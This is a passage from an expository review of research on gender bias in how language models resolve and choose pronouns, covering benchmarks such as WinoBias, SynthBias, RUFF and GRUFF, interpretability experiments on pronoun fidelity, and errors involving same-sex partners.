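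As a check, Kotek and colleagues added names, as in "Mary, the doctor, phoned John, the nurse". All four models then linked "she" to Mary and "he" to John at least 97% of the time, whatever their jobs. This shows that a name can override a job stereotype, but since a name is itself a gender cue, it isn't evidence that the meaning of a sentence can do the same.

The researchers also compared the models' choices with US employment figures and with people's ratings of how male or female each job seems. The choices followed the ratings more closely, especially for "he" (rank correlation of 0.67, versus 0.50 for the employment figures). With "she", the models chose stereotypically female jobs more often than women's share of those jobs would suggest, and stereotypically male jobs less often. Kotek and colleagues conclude that the models amplify stereotypes about women's work.

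Part of this effect is arithmetic. In the labour statistics behind WinoBias, women are 90% of nurses and 38% of physicians. A model choosing between a nurse and a physician as the referent of "she" can't match both percentages, because they add up to more than 100%, so it must choose at least one of the two less often than the statistics indicate. This could explain the shortfall for stereotypically male jobs, but not the excess for stereotypically female ones.

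After each answer, the researchers asked whether the pronoun could refer to the other person instead. Three of the models agreed that it could in 64%, 82% and 85% of cases, and the fourth in only 26%. The model that agreed most often had named a single person in over 99% of its first answers. It could evidently recognise the ambiguity but rarely mentioned it unless asked.

The models' explanations were often wrong. In one sentence, a teaching assistant reminds a professor that "he" or "she" can't go home until the grading is done. One model linked "he" to the professor, saying that "professor" was the closest noun. It gave the same reason for linking "she" to the teaching assistant, although "professor" is still closer. About a fifth of all explanations appealed to grammar in this way, even though grammar allowed both answers. Others stated the stereotype openly, such as by calling the nurse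 the only female person in the sentence. Kotek and colleagues call these explanations rationalisations because the models' choices fit gender stereotypes better than they fit the stated reasons.

### Errors when the sentence has an answer

Kotek and colleagues also cite a test in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor ran two OpenAI models on WinoBias. GPT-3.5 was wrong on 34% of the anti-stereotypical sentences and 12% of the pro-stereotypical ones. GPT-4 was wrong on 26% and 8%.

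The newest results come from Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*. They told five open-weight models to reason step by step before choosing one of the two occupations, and collected ten answers for each sentence, five for each order of the options. They then repeated the test on sentences containing common English learners' mistakes. The last column below shows the results when about 20% of the words had mistakes, the upper end of the usual range in learners' writing.

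| Model | Released | Accuracy, pro-stereotypical | Accuracy, anti-stereotypical | Bias gap | Bias gap with learner errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 89.0% | 59.8% | 29.2 | 31.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2024 | 90.7% | 70.7% | 20.0 | 23.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 2025 | 94.7% | 78.7% | 16.0 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2024 | 95.3% | 83.9% | 11.5 | 14.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2024 | 96.7% | 90.0% | 6.7 | 10.4 |

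The bias gap is more than four times as large for Llama as for the largest Qwen model, so more accurate models give fewer stereotyped answers. But the errors they still make follow stereotypes about as strongly. Llama was wrong 3.7 times as often on anti-stereotypical sentences as on pro-stereotypical ones (40.2% and 11.0%). The ratio was 3.0 for Qwen2.5 32B (10.0% and 3.3%), between 3.2 and 4.0 for the other three models, 2.8 for GPT-3.5 and 3.2 for GPT-4. A model without stereotypes should make errors about equally often on both kinds of sentence. The more accurate models seem instead to resolve more pronouns from the meaning of the sentence, and to rely on the stereotype about as often in the rest.

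The learner errors support this reading. They widened the gap in every model, but the ratio of anti-stereotypical to pro-stereotypical errors fell slightly in all five. The models failed on more sentences of both kinds, without relying more on the stereotype when they failed. In one sentence, a carpenter stops a housekeeper "and helped him". Mistral correctly chose the housekeeper in all ten answers. After Marcuzzi and colleagues misspelled "The", inserted a stray "at" and changed "helped" to "help", Mistral chose the carpenter in eight of ten answers, and one of its explanations was that "housekeeper" usually refers to a woman. With "her" and the same mistakes, it still chose the housekeeper every time.

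A person who writes imperfect English may therefore get more stereotyped answers than a test in perfect English would predict. However, a program generated the mistakes in this study, and real learners also make other kinds, such as putting words in the wrong order.

Marcuzzi and colleagues tested only models with up to 32 billion parameters because of their budget. There appear to be no comparable results for the leading commercial models of 2026. The trend in the table suggests that those models would have a small gap on WinoBias, but by now a small gap could also arise because the models saw the sentences in training.

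### Whether the bias survives only in ambiguous sentences

If the remaining errors come only from sentences that people also find ambiguous, then greater accuracy has confined the bias to those sentences. WinoBias can't be used to test this because its type 1 sentences vary too much in how clear they are. Wang and colleagues point to one in which a mechanic gives a clerk a present "because it was his birthday", where "his" clearly refers to the clerk. In another, a developer argues with a designer "because she did not like the design", and "she" could be either of them. WinoBias lists the developer as the correct answer, so a model that chooses the designer is marked wrong for a reasonable reading.

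Wang and colleagues therefore built a new test, SynthBias, that separates ambiguous sentences from clear ones. They had GPT-4o write sentences about pairs of WinoBias occupations, and at least four people judged each sentence. A sentence counted as ambiguous if at least 75% of its judges thought the pronoun could refer to either person. It counted as clear if at least 75% accepted one person as the referent and fewer than 25% accepted the other. This left 14,132 ambiguous sentences and 17,624 clear ones.

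The team compared the next-word probabilities of ten open models, eight from 2023 and two versions of Llama 3 from 2024. Llama 3 70B was the most accurate, scoring 96.8% on the WinoBias sentences where grammar determines the referent but 86.4% on the SynthBias sentences that people found clear. Its fairness score also fell, from 0.92 to 0.78, so gender still affected its answers on the clear SynthBias sentences.

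However, people judged each sentence with only one pronoun, and the researchers then swapped the pronoun to create the other version. Some sentences may have seemed clear only because the pronoun fitted a stereotype. One sentence classed as clear is "The carpenter fixed the roof while the tailor completed his tasks below", where "his" could arguably refer to the carpenter or the tailor. Having people judge every version, as Xie and colleagues did for stories, would have removed such cases.

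Wang and colleagues used perplexity to measure the certainty of models' predictions on the ambiguous sentences. Here it runs from 1 (completely certain) to 2 (a 50% probability for each person). Llama 3 70B averaged 1.36, equivalent to giving one person 91% and the other 9%. Its perplexity was nearly as low for sentences in which most people thought the pronoun could refer to either person.

Llama 3 70B also fell from third to eighth in fairness among the ten models when the ambiguous sentences came from SynthBias instead of WinoBias. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model's bias shows when the context doesn't indicate who the pronoun refers to. The drop in rank is weaker evidence than the certainty figure, because some of the published fairness scores are lower than the published formula allows.

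The evidence so far suggests that as models have become more accurate, they make fewer stereotyped errors in sentences where the referent is clear, though they still make some, and that stereotyping has fallen much less in ambiguous sentences. Someone who accepts base rates as evidence could defend a stereotyped guess about an ambiguous pronoun, but that wouldn't justify near-certainty or an answer that leaves out the other possible referent.

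### The effect of reasoning first

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which gives them a chance to notice that a sentence is ambiguous. The clearest evidence that this helps comes from BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. In its ambiguous questions, the text doesn't contain the answer, so the correct choice is an option such as "unknown". *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) reports on a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025. The model answered 97.1% of the ambiguous gender questions correctly with its reasoning and 27.6% without it.

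This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. The model was trained to reason before answering, so switching the reasoning off may have made it worse at everything. BBQ also offers "unknown" as an option, while a person asking a chatbot who was late usually does not.

Reasoning can also introduce a stereotype. *Does Reasoning Introduce Bias?* (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1's reasoning to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 32B, with and without the stereotyped steps. The test used questions that these models had answered correctly but that versions of them trained on DeepSeek-R1's output had got wrong. Removing the stereotyped steps raised accuracy on these questions by 52 points for Llama and 72 for Qwen. Because the test included only questions that the trained versions got wrong, the results show that stereotyped reasoning can cause errors, but not how often it does.

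Both of these studies used question answering, and models trained to reason at length may behave differently when they resolve pronouns. In Marcuzzi and colleagues' test, the five models were ordinary chat models prompted to reason. All five still had a bias gap, and they sometimes cited the stereotype in their reasoning to justify the answer.

### Gender combined with other identities

Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Intersectional Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model resolves pronouns differently when a sentence also mentions someone's race, age, wealth or other characteristics. They added 25 labels, such as "young", "poor", "Muslim" and "transgender", to WinoBias sentences. They put a label before the occupation the pronoun refers to, before the other occupation, or put contrasting labels, such as "young" and "old", before both. The resulting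 dataset, WinoIdentity, has 245,700 prompts, including the unlabelled sentences and versions with masculine and feminine pronouns.

They measured a model's confidence as the probability of the right occupation minus the probability of the wrong one. A confidence of 1 means the model is certain and right, 0 that it is undecided, and −1 that it is certain and wrong. For each characteristic, they took the difference between the groups with the highest and lowest average confidence. For age, the groups are young men, old men, young women and old women.

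The five models were Pythia 12B, Falcon 40B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, all from 2023, and Llama 3 70B, from 2024. When the label was attached to the right occupation, the largest difference was 0.40. It occurred in Mistral with wealth labels, on sentences where grammar determines who the pronoun refers to. Without labels, Mistral's confidence differed by 0.18 between masculine and feminine pronouns.

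Labelling a person in a sentence can reduce a model's confidence much more than its accuracy. In sentences where grammar determines who the pronoun refers to, labelling that person reduced Llama 3's accuracy only from 96.9% to 93.7%, but its average confidence fell from 0.81 to 0.26. Even labels that writers rarely mention, such as "White" and "cisgender", reduced confidence. Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rely more on memorised sentences than on reasoning.

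Part of the drop has a simpler explanation. If a sentence mentions "the young nurse", a model may continue "The pronoun refers to the" with "young", which lowers the probability of "nurse" even if the model has resolved the pronoun correctly. This fits the finding that Llama 3's confidence stayed at 0.74 when the label was on the wrong person. Some labels may also be more natural to repeat than others, which would create differences between groups that are unrelated to bias.

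To check whether any added word would have the same effect, Khan and colleagues tried words like "confused", "relaxed" and "normal". Llama 3's confidence fell with these words too, from 0.85 to 0.50 for masculine pronouns and from 0.78 to 0.45 for feminine ones. The difference between the genders stayed small, at about 0.05. But this check compares men and women described with the same word, while the 0.40 difference for wealth also involves different words, "rich" and "poor". The check doesn't measure the difference in confidence between words like "confused" and "normal".

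The results for individual jobs are more convincing, because both people in those sentences had a label. When the right answer was a mechanic and the pronoun was feminine, Mistral's average confidence was −0.07 without labels, so it slightly favoured the wrong person. The average fell to −0.11 if the mechanic was transgender and −0.24 if she was gay. For male-dominated jobs like this one, Mistral was confident and correct with masculine pronouns.

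Khan and colleagues also had Mistral reason before answering. In the unlabelled sentences where grammar determines the referent, this reduced the difference in confidence between masculine and feminine pronouns from 0.18 to 0.05. Confidence fell for both, but the gap narrowed because it fell more for masculine pronouns (from 0.78 to 0.53) than for feminine ones (from 0.60 to 0.48).

### English and German

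Bartl, Murphy and Leavy (2025), in *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs*, studied how models refer to people after a first mention. They adapted an experiment that other researchers ran with French readers. The first sentence mentions a group using a masculine, feminine or neutral noun, such as "sportsmen", "sportswomen" or "athletes". The second refers to some of "the men", "the women" or "the people", and the researchers measured the probability the models gave each word. They also tested sentences about one person, with "he", "she" and "they" in the second sentence.

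The English models ranged from GPT-2 (2019) to Qwen2.5 32B (2024). They mostly matched the gender of the first noun, so "women" was the most probable word after "sportswomen". The masculine bias appeared when the first noun was gender-neutral. After words like "athletes", Qwen2.5 32B assigned "men" about three times the probability of "women". Even after a feminine noun, "men" was more probable than the neutral "people".

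German traditionally uses the masculine plural for a mixed group, so it has no simple equivalent of "athletes". Writers who want to include everyone can use both the masculine and feminine forms or join them with a character, as in *Akademiker\*innen* for "academics". Bartl and colleagues tested eight forms on one model, Leo Mistral 7B. *Männer* ("men") was always the most probable continuation, even after a noun that explicitly referred to women, but the inclusive forms still raised the probability of the words for "women" and "people".

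The German wording may explain some of the difference. The English version has "some of the men", which has to refer to people already mentioned, while the German has *einige Männer* ("some men"), which can introduce new people. A model can therefore predict that men will appear next without treating the women in the first sentence as men.

The results also changed when the researchers let the model write its own text. In 160 German continuations, it mostly used feminine words after feminine nouns and neutral words after inclusive ones, often by repeating the original noun. Only one person labelled the continuations, so Bartl and colleagues call this experiment a pilot. Still, it suggests that the strong German bias appears mainly when the model has to choose between three particular words.

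*GRUFF* (2026) found less bias in German than in English on a related task, pronoun fidelity, in which a model must keep using the pronoun a text has given for a person. The models did about equally well with *er* ("he") and *sie* ("she"), probably because German job titles usually show a person's gender too, giving the model a second cue. Grammatical gender can therefore help models when the text states a person's gender, although the masculine plural can mislead them when it doesn't.

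## Why language models lose track of a person's stated pronouns

A language model that writes about people has to choose pronouns for them as well as interpret the pronouns it reads. Suppose that one word is missing from this text:

*The technician was tired because they had slept badly. The customer was cheerful because she had just had good news. The technician said that ___ had finished the repair.*

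The missing word is "they", because the text has already used that pronoun for the technician. A model that writes "she" has probably repeated the most recent pronoun, and a model that writes "he" has probably relied on an association between technicians and men. Both errors misgender the technician. Pronoun fidelity is the ability to keep using a person's stated pronoun.

### One sentence about someone else

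*Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs* (Gautam, Bingert and colleagues, 2024) introduces RUFF, a test of whether models keep using a person's stated pronoun. Each item starts with a sentence that gives a person's occupation and pronoun. Next come up to five "distractor" sentences about a second person with a different pronoun. The last sentence returns to the first person and leaves a blank for the pronoun. The 60 occupations come from Winogender, and the pronouns are "he", "she", "they" and "xe". Combining the parts gives more than 5 million items, from which the team drew samples of 2,160. Two people filled in 600 blanks each, and both got 99.8% right.

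The team tested 37 language models with between 11 million and 70 billion parameters. For most of them, it put each of the four pronouns in the blank and took the most probable version as the model's answer, so guessing would score 25%. (*Agree to Disagree?* (2025) measures how often this method and a model's written answers disagree, on RUFF and other tests.)

When the text mentioned only one person, every model did better than guessing, and the best was right 95% of the time. Accuracy was highest for "he", lower for "she" and lowest for "they" and "xe", although many larger models did better with "xe" than with "they". But a model could get these scores without connecting pronouns with people, because the only pronoun in such a text is the right one and the model can simply repeat it.

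Adding one sentence about someone else lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points on average. Decoder-only models, the type behind most chatbots, process text from left to right, and they got worse with each further sentence. With five such sentences, Llama 2 70B was right only 37% of the time. Encoder-only models such as BERT, which process the whole text at once, did worst with one added sentence and partly recovered as more were added. One of them, MosaicBERT, scored 87% with five.

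Gautam and colleagues suggest that encoder-only models can relate the two mentions of the technician more directly, while training on predicting the next word may make decoder-only models favour recent words. A shortcut could also inflate any model's score, because the right pronoun in RUFF is always the first one in the text.

To separate distraction from bias, the team recorded each model's default, the pronoun it chose when given only the final sentence. Wrong answers counted as distraction if they repeated the second person's pronoun and as bias if they matched the default. The team excluded items in which these two pronouns were the same. Distraction and bias together accounted for 74% to 93% of the remaining errors. In decoder-only models, the share due to distraction grew with each added sentence, to almost 85%. In encoder-only models, distraction became less common and bias more common.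 Larger models were generally more distractible than smaller ones, but less biased.

FLAN-T5 xxl did worse when told to think step by step, though it was the only model the team tried this on. Training models to reason has worked better. In *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models*, Gautam (2026) compared six open models with versions that DeepSeek had trained further, mostly on worked solutions in mathematics, code and logic. Across six pronoun tests, including RUFF with no distractor and with one, the further-trained versions had a relative gain in accuracy of 31%. But most of them still did only slightly better than random guessing on the tests that involve two people.

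Some of the gain probably came from instruction training, since five of the six original models had none. The sixth, Llama 3.3 70B, already had it, and got worse at RUFF without distractors. In a further comparison using four of the models, ordinary instruction training generally improved pronoun fidelity more than DeepSeek's training did. All of these models are well behind the best of 2026, which may do much better. RUFF's tests left out commercial models for the same reason as WinoPron's.

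### Earlier experiments inside language models

Counting errors doesn't show why a model used the wrong pronoun. If that pronoun belongs to another person in the text and also fits a stereotype, the error could come from either distraction or bias. Researchers can learn more by changing something inside the model and checking whether its answer changes.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, were the first to study gender bias in this way. In one example, a model continues "The nurse said that" with "she" 22.4% of the time and "he" 3.1%, a ratio of "he" to "she" of 0.14. After "The man said that", it chooses "she" 2.4% of the time and "he" 31.5%, a ratio of 13.1. The researchers then ran the nurse sentence again, but replaced the internal state of one component of the model with its state from the man sentence. If this raises the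 ratio, the component must carry information about gender that affects the choice of pronoun.

They did something similar with WinoBias sentences, swapping "she" for "he" and intervening on attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier words. In GPT-2 small, changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them, and most of the important heads were in the middle layers. The models also gave "they" low probabilities. After "The [occupation] said that", the smallest model never gave "they" a probability above 4.2%, while "he" reached 31.8% for some occupations.

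A later study of the same model, *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (Chintam, Beloch and colleagues, 2023), found most of the important heads elsewhere, in the final layers. It applied three methods to GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about the nurse, and five heads were among the ten most important by all three methods. Chintam and colleagues think the choice of test sentences explains the difference from the earlier study. A part of the model that matters for "The nurse said that" may matter little for a WinoBias sentence. *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (2025) traced gender bias to particular connections between components in GPT-2 and Llama 2, but these connections were also highly unstable, according to later researchers.

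Even when researchers can locate a model's gender stereotypes, the same parts of the model may also hold knowledge it needs. Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, compared prompts like "The nurse is nice, isn't", where "she" reflects a stereotype, with prompts like "The sister is nice, isn't", where "she" follows from the meaning of the noun. For each kind of prompt, they looked for the smallest set of connections that could reproduce at least 80% of the model's behaviour. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two sets overlapped heavily, and each could reproduce most of the model's behaviour on the other kind of prompt. Switching off the neurons most responsible for stereotypes also sharply reduced the models' ability to choose the right pronoun for words like "sister".

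### Three candidate mechanisms

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* uses interventions of this kind to explain errors like those in the technician example. It tests whether three mechanisms are at work:

- **Binding:** the model connects the technician with "they" and retrieves the pair when it reaches the blank.
- **Recency:** the model copies the latest pronoun, which is "she".
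- **Stereotype:** the occupation calls up its usual pronoun, which for a technician is "he".

The researchers studied ten chat models from four families, using RUFF items with "he", "she" and "they". They left out neopronouns, which models usually split into several pieces, so the findings may not apply to people who use them. Guessing among three pronouns would score 33%. These are the models' accuracies before any intervention, with the last three columns showing the results for each pronoun when the text includes a second person:

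| Model | One person | Two people | he | she | they |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.2% | 51.2% | 33.3% | 24.4% | 97.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.4% | 48.8% | 51.2% | 33.3% | 62.2% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 55.4% | 42.8% | 62.5% | 61.9% | 3.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 69.6% | 46.0% | 98.8% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 71.4% | 63.6% | 82.7% | 79.8% | 27.4% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 85.4% | 51.6% | 41.7% | 45.8% | 67.7% |
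| Gemma 2 9B | 93.6% | 80.4% | 88.7% | 71.4% | 81.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 94.2% | 74.2% | 78.6% | 86.3% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.4% | 43.2% | 90.5% | 34.5% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 93.2% | 82.0% | 78.0% | 84.5% | 83.5% |

Every model did worse when the text included a second person. "They" was the hardest pronoun for five of the models but the easiest for three. Llama 3.1 8B was almost always right when the answer was "they" and usually wrong otherwise, which suggests that it tends to choose "they" in texts about two people rather than keep track of each person.

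The "stereotype" in this study is the pronoun a model prefers for an occupation when it sees only the final sentence. This default doesn't always depend on the job. OLMo 2 1B preferred "he" even for nurses, while OLMo 2 7B preferred "she" for most jobs, including surgeon. The default also may not predict what a model does with a longer text. Despite its preference for "she", OLMo 2 7B was right three times as often with "he" when the text included two people.

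### Swapping part of the model's state

The main experiment is called an interchange intervention. This is how it can test for binding:

1. Run the model on a base text in which the technician is "they" and the customer is "he". The stereotype for technicians is also "he".
2. Run the model on a source text in which the technician is "she".
3. Run the base text again. At one layer, replace part of the model's internal state with the same part from the source text, then let the later layers finish the calculation.
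4. Look at the answer. If the replaced part holds the technician's stated pronoun, the answer should now be "she", a word that doesn't appear in the base text.

The difficulty is knowing which part to replace. A model's internal state is a long list of numbers, and the information about one pronoun may be spread over many of them. The method therefore rotates the state first, which means describing it along new axes, so that the relevant information is gathered in one block. With a single source text, the formula is

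F\*(b) = R⁻¹( keep[R F(b)] + swap[R F(s)] )

F(b) and F(s) are the states for the base and source texts, and R is the rotation. "Keep" takes everything outside the block from the base text, and "swap" takes the block from the source text. R⁻¹ reverses the rotation so the model can continue from the new state, F\*(b).

Suppose a state had only two numbers, (3, 1) for the base text and (2, 6) for the source text, and the pronoun depended on the first number minus the second. Apart from a scaling factor, the new axes would be the sum and this difference, so the states would become (4, 2) and (8, −4). Combining the base text's sum with the source text's difference gives (4, −4), and reversing the rotation turns this into (0, 4). Neither number appears in the original states, but their difference is the same as the source text's, so the model should now give the source text's pronoun.

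The real method learns the rotation and the block size from examples, adjusting both until the swaps produce the answers that a mechanism predicts. Its score is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer in examples it has not trained on.

The researchers ran this search on the six smaller models, with up to 13 billion parameters. In each model, they found a layer where swapping could produce the answers each mechanism predicts, with scores from 60% to 100%. No mechanism had the highest score in all six. These results show that information of all three kinds can change the answer, but not how much a model relies on each kind without intervention, especially since the method trains the rotation to produce the predicted answers.

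The researchers then tested whether the three blocks were distinct by applying the rotation learned for one mechanism to texts designed to isolate another. Recency was clearly distinct. In Gemma 2 9B, its rotation scored 99% on one set of texts, while the other two scored 26% and 14%. On another set, it scored 0%, while they scored 44% and 70%. But the rotations for binding and stereotype tended to do well or badly on the same texts. The researchers conclude that all three mechanisms are separable, but in their own test, binding and stereotype behave like one overlapping block. Veloso and Schütze found a similar overlap between stereotypes and word meanings. In both cases, the model apparently doesn't separate the different reasons for connecting a noun with a pronoun.

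### How much the mechanisms explain

To see how the mechanisms combine, the researchers fitted a simple formula to each of the ten models. Every pronoun *a* gets a score:

score(a) = w_B × [a is the stated pronoun] + w_R × [a is the latest pronoun] + w_S × [a is the stereotypical pronoun]

Each bracket is 1 if its statement is true and 0 if false. The weights for recency and stereotype can differ between pronouns. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, as in a mention-ranking system. With invented weights of 0.5 for binding, 2 for recency and 1 for stereotype, "she" gets 63% in the technician example, "he" 23% and "they" 14%. If the customer's pronoun were "he", recency and stereotype would favour the same pronoun, and "he" would get 88%.

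The researchers report that this mixture accounts for 91% to 99.5% of the models' behaviour. These figures measure how similar the mixture's probabilities are to the models' own, not how many answers it predicts correctly. High values are easy to reach. If a model gives one pronoun 80% and the other two 10% each, a formula that gives every pronoun one third is about 83% similar to it.

The changes from removing a mechanism are more informative. In eight of the ten models, the fit worsened most when the researchers removed both recency and stereotype. For Qwen2.5 7B, this lowered the similarity from 91.5% to 70.0%. Removing binding usually made little difference, and for OLMo 2 13B it raised the similarity from 95.3% to 97.5%. The researchers conclude that the models rely mainly on recency and stereotype, and little on binding.

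This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the accuracy of the best models. When the text includes a second person, the latest pronoun is always wrong, and a fixed pronoun for each occupation would be right only about a third of the time. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 72B were right more than 80% of the time, so they must have used the technician's stated pronoun, either through binding or by repeating the first pronoun in the text. The improvement for OLMo 2 13B is also suspicious, because the full formula reduces to the shorter one when the weight on binding is zero and so should fit at least as well. Small differences in these scores are probably noise.

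### Two ways of copying a pronoun

The researchers also looked for the attention heads that carry the pronoun to the blank. They compared texts that differed only in whether the technician or the customer came first. A head that retrieves the technician together with a pronoun should favour the same pronoun in either order, while a head that repeats recent words should favour whichever pronoun came last. To check what these heads do, they switched the heads off and measured accuracy on 50 new examples.

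Retrieving the pair depended mostly on a small number of attention heads. In OLMo 2 1B, switching off 11 of them cut accuracy from 94% to 16%, while switching off 11 random heads lowered it by only 7 points. In Qwen2.5 7B, switching off 29 cut it from 88% to 30%. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception, because switching off the selected heads lowered accuracy no more than switching off random ones.

Repeating recent words was spread across more heads. In OLMo 2 1B, the researchers had to switch off 72 of these heads to lower accuracy from 80% to 44%, and switching off 72 random heads lowered it by 22 points. In Qwen2.5 7B, however, switching off a single head of this kind raised accuracy from 46% to 90%. The researchers take this as a sign that the two ways of copying compete, so weakening one can let the other determine the answer.

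They also suggest that binding and stereotyping both depend on the attention heads that retrieve a pair. The pronoun in the pair may come from the text or from what the model learned in training, which would explain why the two mechanisms overlap. If this is right, disabling these heads to remove stereotypes would also make the model worse at remembering that the technician uses "they".

### When the noun also shows gender

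All of these interventions used English, where "technician" doesn't indicate gender. German job titles and their articles usually do. A male vet is *der Tierarzt*, and a female vet is *die Tierärztin*. *GRUFF*, the German counterpart of RUFF, tests how much these cues help. It has more than seven million items, with masculine, feminine and two gender-neutral forms of each noun. Three people filled in the blanks in a sample of 600 items without a mistake.

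The seven models tested, which had between 110 million and 70 billion parameters, chose *er* ("he") and *sie* ("she") almost perfectly from the article and noun alone. Their accuracy fell sharply when the text included a second person. With one distractor sentence, 57% to 86% of errors, depending on the model, repeated the second person's pronoun. A recent pronoun can therefore override both the grammar of the sentence and the pronoun stated earlier.

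Some occupations also biased the models towards one gender, even when the article and noun showed the other. When the blank needed an object pronoun, the models chose *ihn* ("him") too often for hairdressers, planners and chefs, and *sie* ("her") too often for counsellors, cashiers and brokers.

The researchers say this pattern suggests stereotyping, but only some of it fits common stereotypes. The preference for "her" with cashiers fits a stereotype, while "him" with hairdressers and "her" with brokers go against stereotypes. The ranking of occupations also changed with grammatical case and mostly differed between models. As with WinoPron, each combination of occupation and case has only one test sentence, so these results may depend on the wording.

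## Same-sex partners

Language systems learn expectations about couples as well as about jobs. If nearly all the wives in a system's training text have husbands, the system learns to treat the word "wife" as evidence that a man is mentioned nearby. The heteronormative assumption that a couple consists of a man and a woman can lead a system to choose the wrong antecedent when a text is about same-sex partners. Even without this assumption, these texts can be difficult to resolve, because when both partners are "she" or both are "he", the pronoun doesn't show which of them the writer means.

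### When a wife implies a husband

In "The lawyer kissed her wife", "her" refers to the lawyer. The expectations that lawyers are men and that wives have husbands both count against this link. If the previous sentence was "Ruth held the door open", a system that gives the lawyer a low score for "her" may choose Ruth instead. That choice still conflicts with the expectation that wives have husbands, because Ruth is now the woman with a wife, but a mention-ranking system has no step that checks for this.

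In other sentences, a wrong answer fits the assumption that anyone with a boyfriend is a woman. In "The patient's boyfriend called an ambulance after he fainted," "he" refers to the patient. A system that relies on this assumption will rule out the patient and conclude that the boyfriend fainted.

Bayes' rule shows how much evidence it takes to overcome this expectation. Suppose that the context favours the patient by 90 to 10, and that the system expects 3% of people with boyfriends to be men (both numbers are invented). The probability that "he" is the patient is then

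0.90 × 0.03 / (0.90 × 0.03 + 0.10 × 1) = 0.027 / 0.127 ≈ 21%

The system would get this right only if the context favoured the patient by more than 33 to 1. If the patient were a woman, the sentence would say "after she fainted", and the boyfriend would not be a candidate.

### When both partners have the same pronoun

In "Claire drove Maria to the airport because she had a flight at six", "she" refers to Maria, but a reader can tell only by knowing why people drive each other to airports. If Claire had driven Mark, the pronoun "he" would have been enough to identify him. A long passage about Claire and Maria raises the same problem at almost every pronoun.

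A system that relies on gender to resolve pronouns can't use it to tell same-sex partners apart, so its mistakes affect these couples more than different-sex couples. The mistakes aren't evidence of bias against same-sex couples, because the system would have as much trouble with two sisters or two male colleagues. Webster and colleagues built the GAP dataset entirely from pairs of names with the same gender. On KnowRef, which also removes gender as a clue, five systems did little better than guessing.

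Newer language models do much better on short sentences of this kind when the sentence has an answer. *Correct-Detect* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, both from 2024, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3, from 2025, on 1,930 sentences, each with two people of the same gender. In about half of the sentences, the meaning favours one person, as in "Matthew emailed Joshua because he wanted to ask a question." The others are ambiguous. The researchers either asked a plain question about the sentence or told the model to answer "Ambiguous" if it found the question ambiguous.

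| | Clear sentences answered correctly | Ambiguous sentences recognised |
|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o, plain question | 87.7% | 22.9% |
| GPT-4o, "Ambiguous" allowed | 41.9% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, plain question | 90.3% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, "Ambiguous" allowed | 86.2% | 5.5% |
| o3, "Ambiguous" allowed | 41.6% | 73.2% |

No model did well on both clear and ambiguous sentences. The comparison with people somewhat favours them, because they could answer "probably Matthew". Shore and colleagues counted this answer as correct for a clear sentence and as recognising the ambiguity in an ambiguous one. The models had no such option with these prompts.

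When the models had the same five options as people, from "definitely" one person to "definitely" the other, they did worse on sentences about women. GPT-4o gave the fully correct answer for 52.3% of the clear sentences about men and 34.9% of those about women. For Llama the figures were 47.9% and 29.3%, and for people 52.9% and 49.1%. If this carries over to longer texts, the models would do worse on texts about two women than on texts about two men. But "probably" answers counted as wrong, and counting them as right raises GPT-4o's overall accuracy from 43% to 80%. GPT-4o, at least, may therefore have been less confident about women rather than more often mistaken.

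### Tests of coreference systems

None of these sentences is about a couple, and no published test appears to give separate coreference scores for same-sex and different-sex couples. Cao and Daumé's documents include people in relationships that aren't heteronormative, but their scores cover the whole collection. In *FanfictionNLP*, Yoder, Khosla and colleagues (2021) tested coreference systems on ten pieces of fan fiction, a genre known for its many LGBTQ+ characters and relationships. Their best fully automatic system had a CoNLL F1 of 71.7, but they didn't break down the score by type of couple.

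The most direct evidence comes from reports of violent deaths in the United States. *Adapting Coreference Resolution for Processing Violent Death Narratives* (Uppunda, Cochran and colleagues, 2021) uses a Centers for Disease Control database of homicides and suicides, in which about 5% of the victims are lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender (LGBT). Social scientists can identify some of these victims from what a report says about their partners, so linking a pronoun to the wrong person can hide this information.

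Uppunda and colleagues annotated 115 reports. In 30 the victim was a man with a female partner, in 30 a woman with a male partner, and 30 were LGBT cases. The other 25 were especially difficult for the system, a later version of Lee and colleagues' system. In one report, about a 50-year-old male victim, the system linked "he" to the wrong person. Uppunda and colleagues attribute this partly to a false presumption about the victim's sexual orientation. That explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing the partner's gender and running the system again.

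Before further training, the system scored only 21.8 (LEA F1) on the reports, mostly because their terse style was so unlike that of its training documents. Training on 20 annotated reports raised the score to 61.4. Adding altered copies of those reports, in which, for example, a "boyfriend" became a "girlfriend" or a "partner", raised it to 62.8. On the 30 LGBT reports, the altered copies raised the score by about five points. These reports made up a third of the 90 in the test, so the gain on them could account for the whole overall improvement of 1.4 points.

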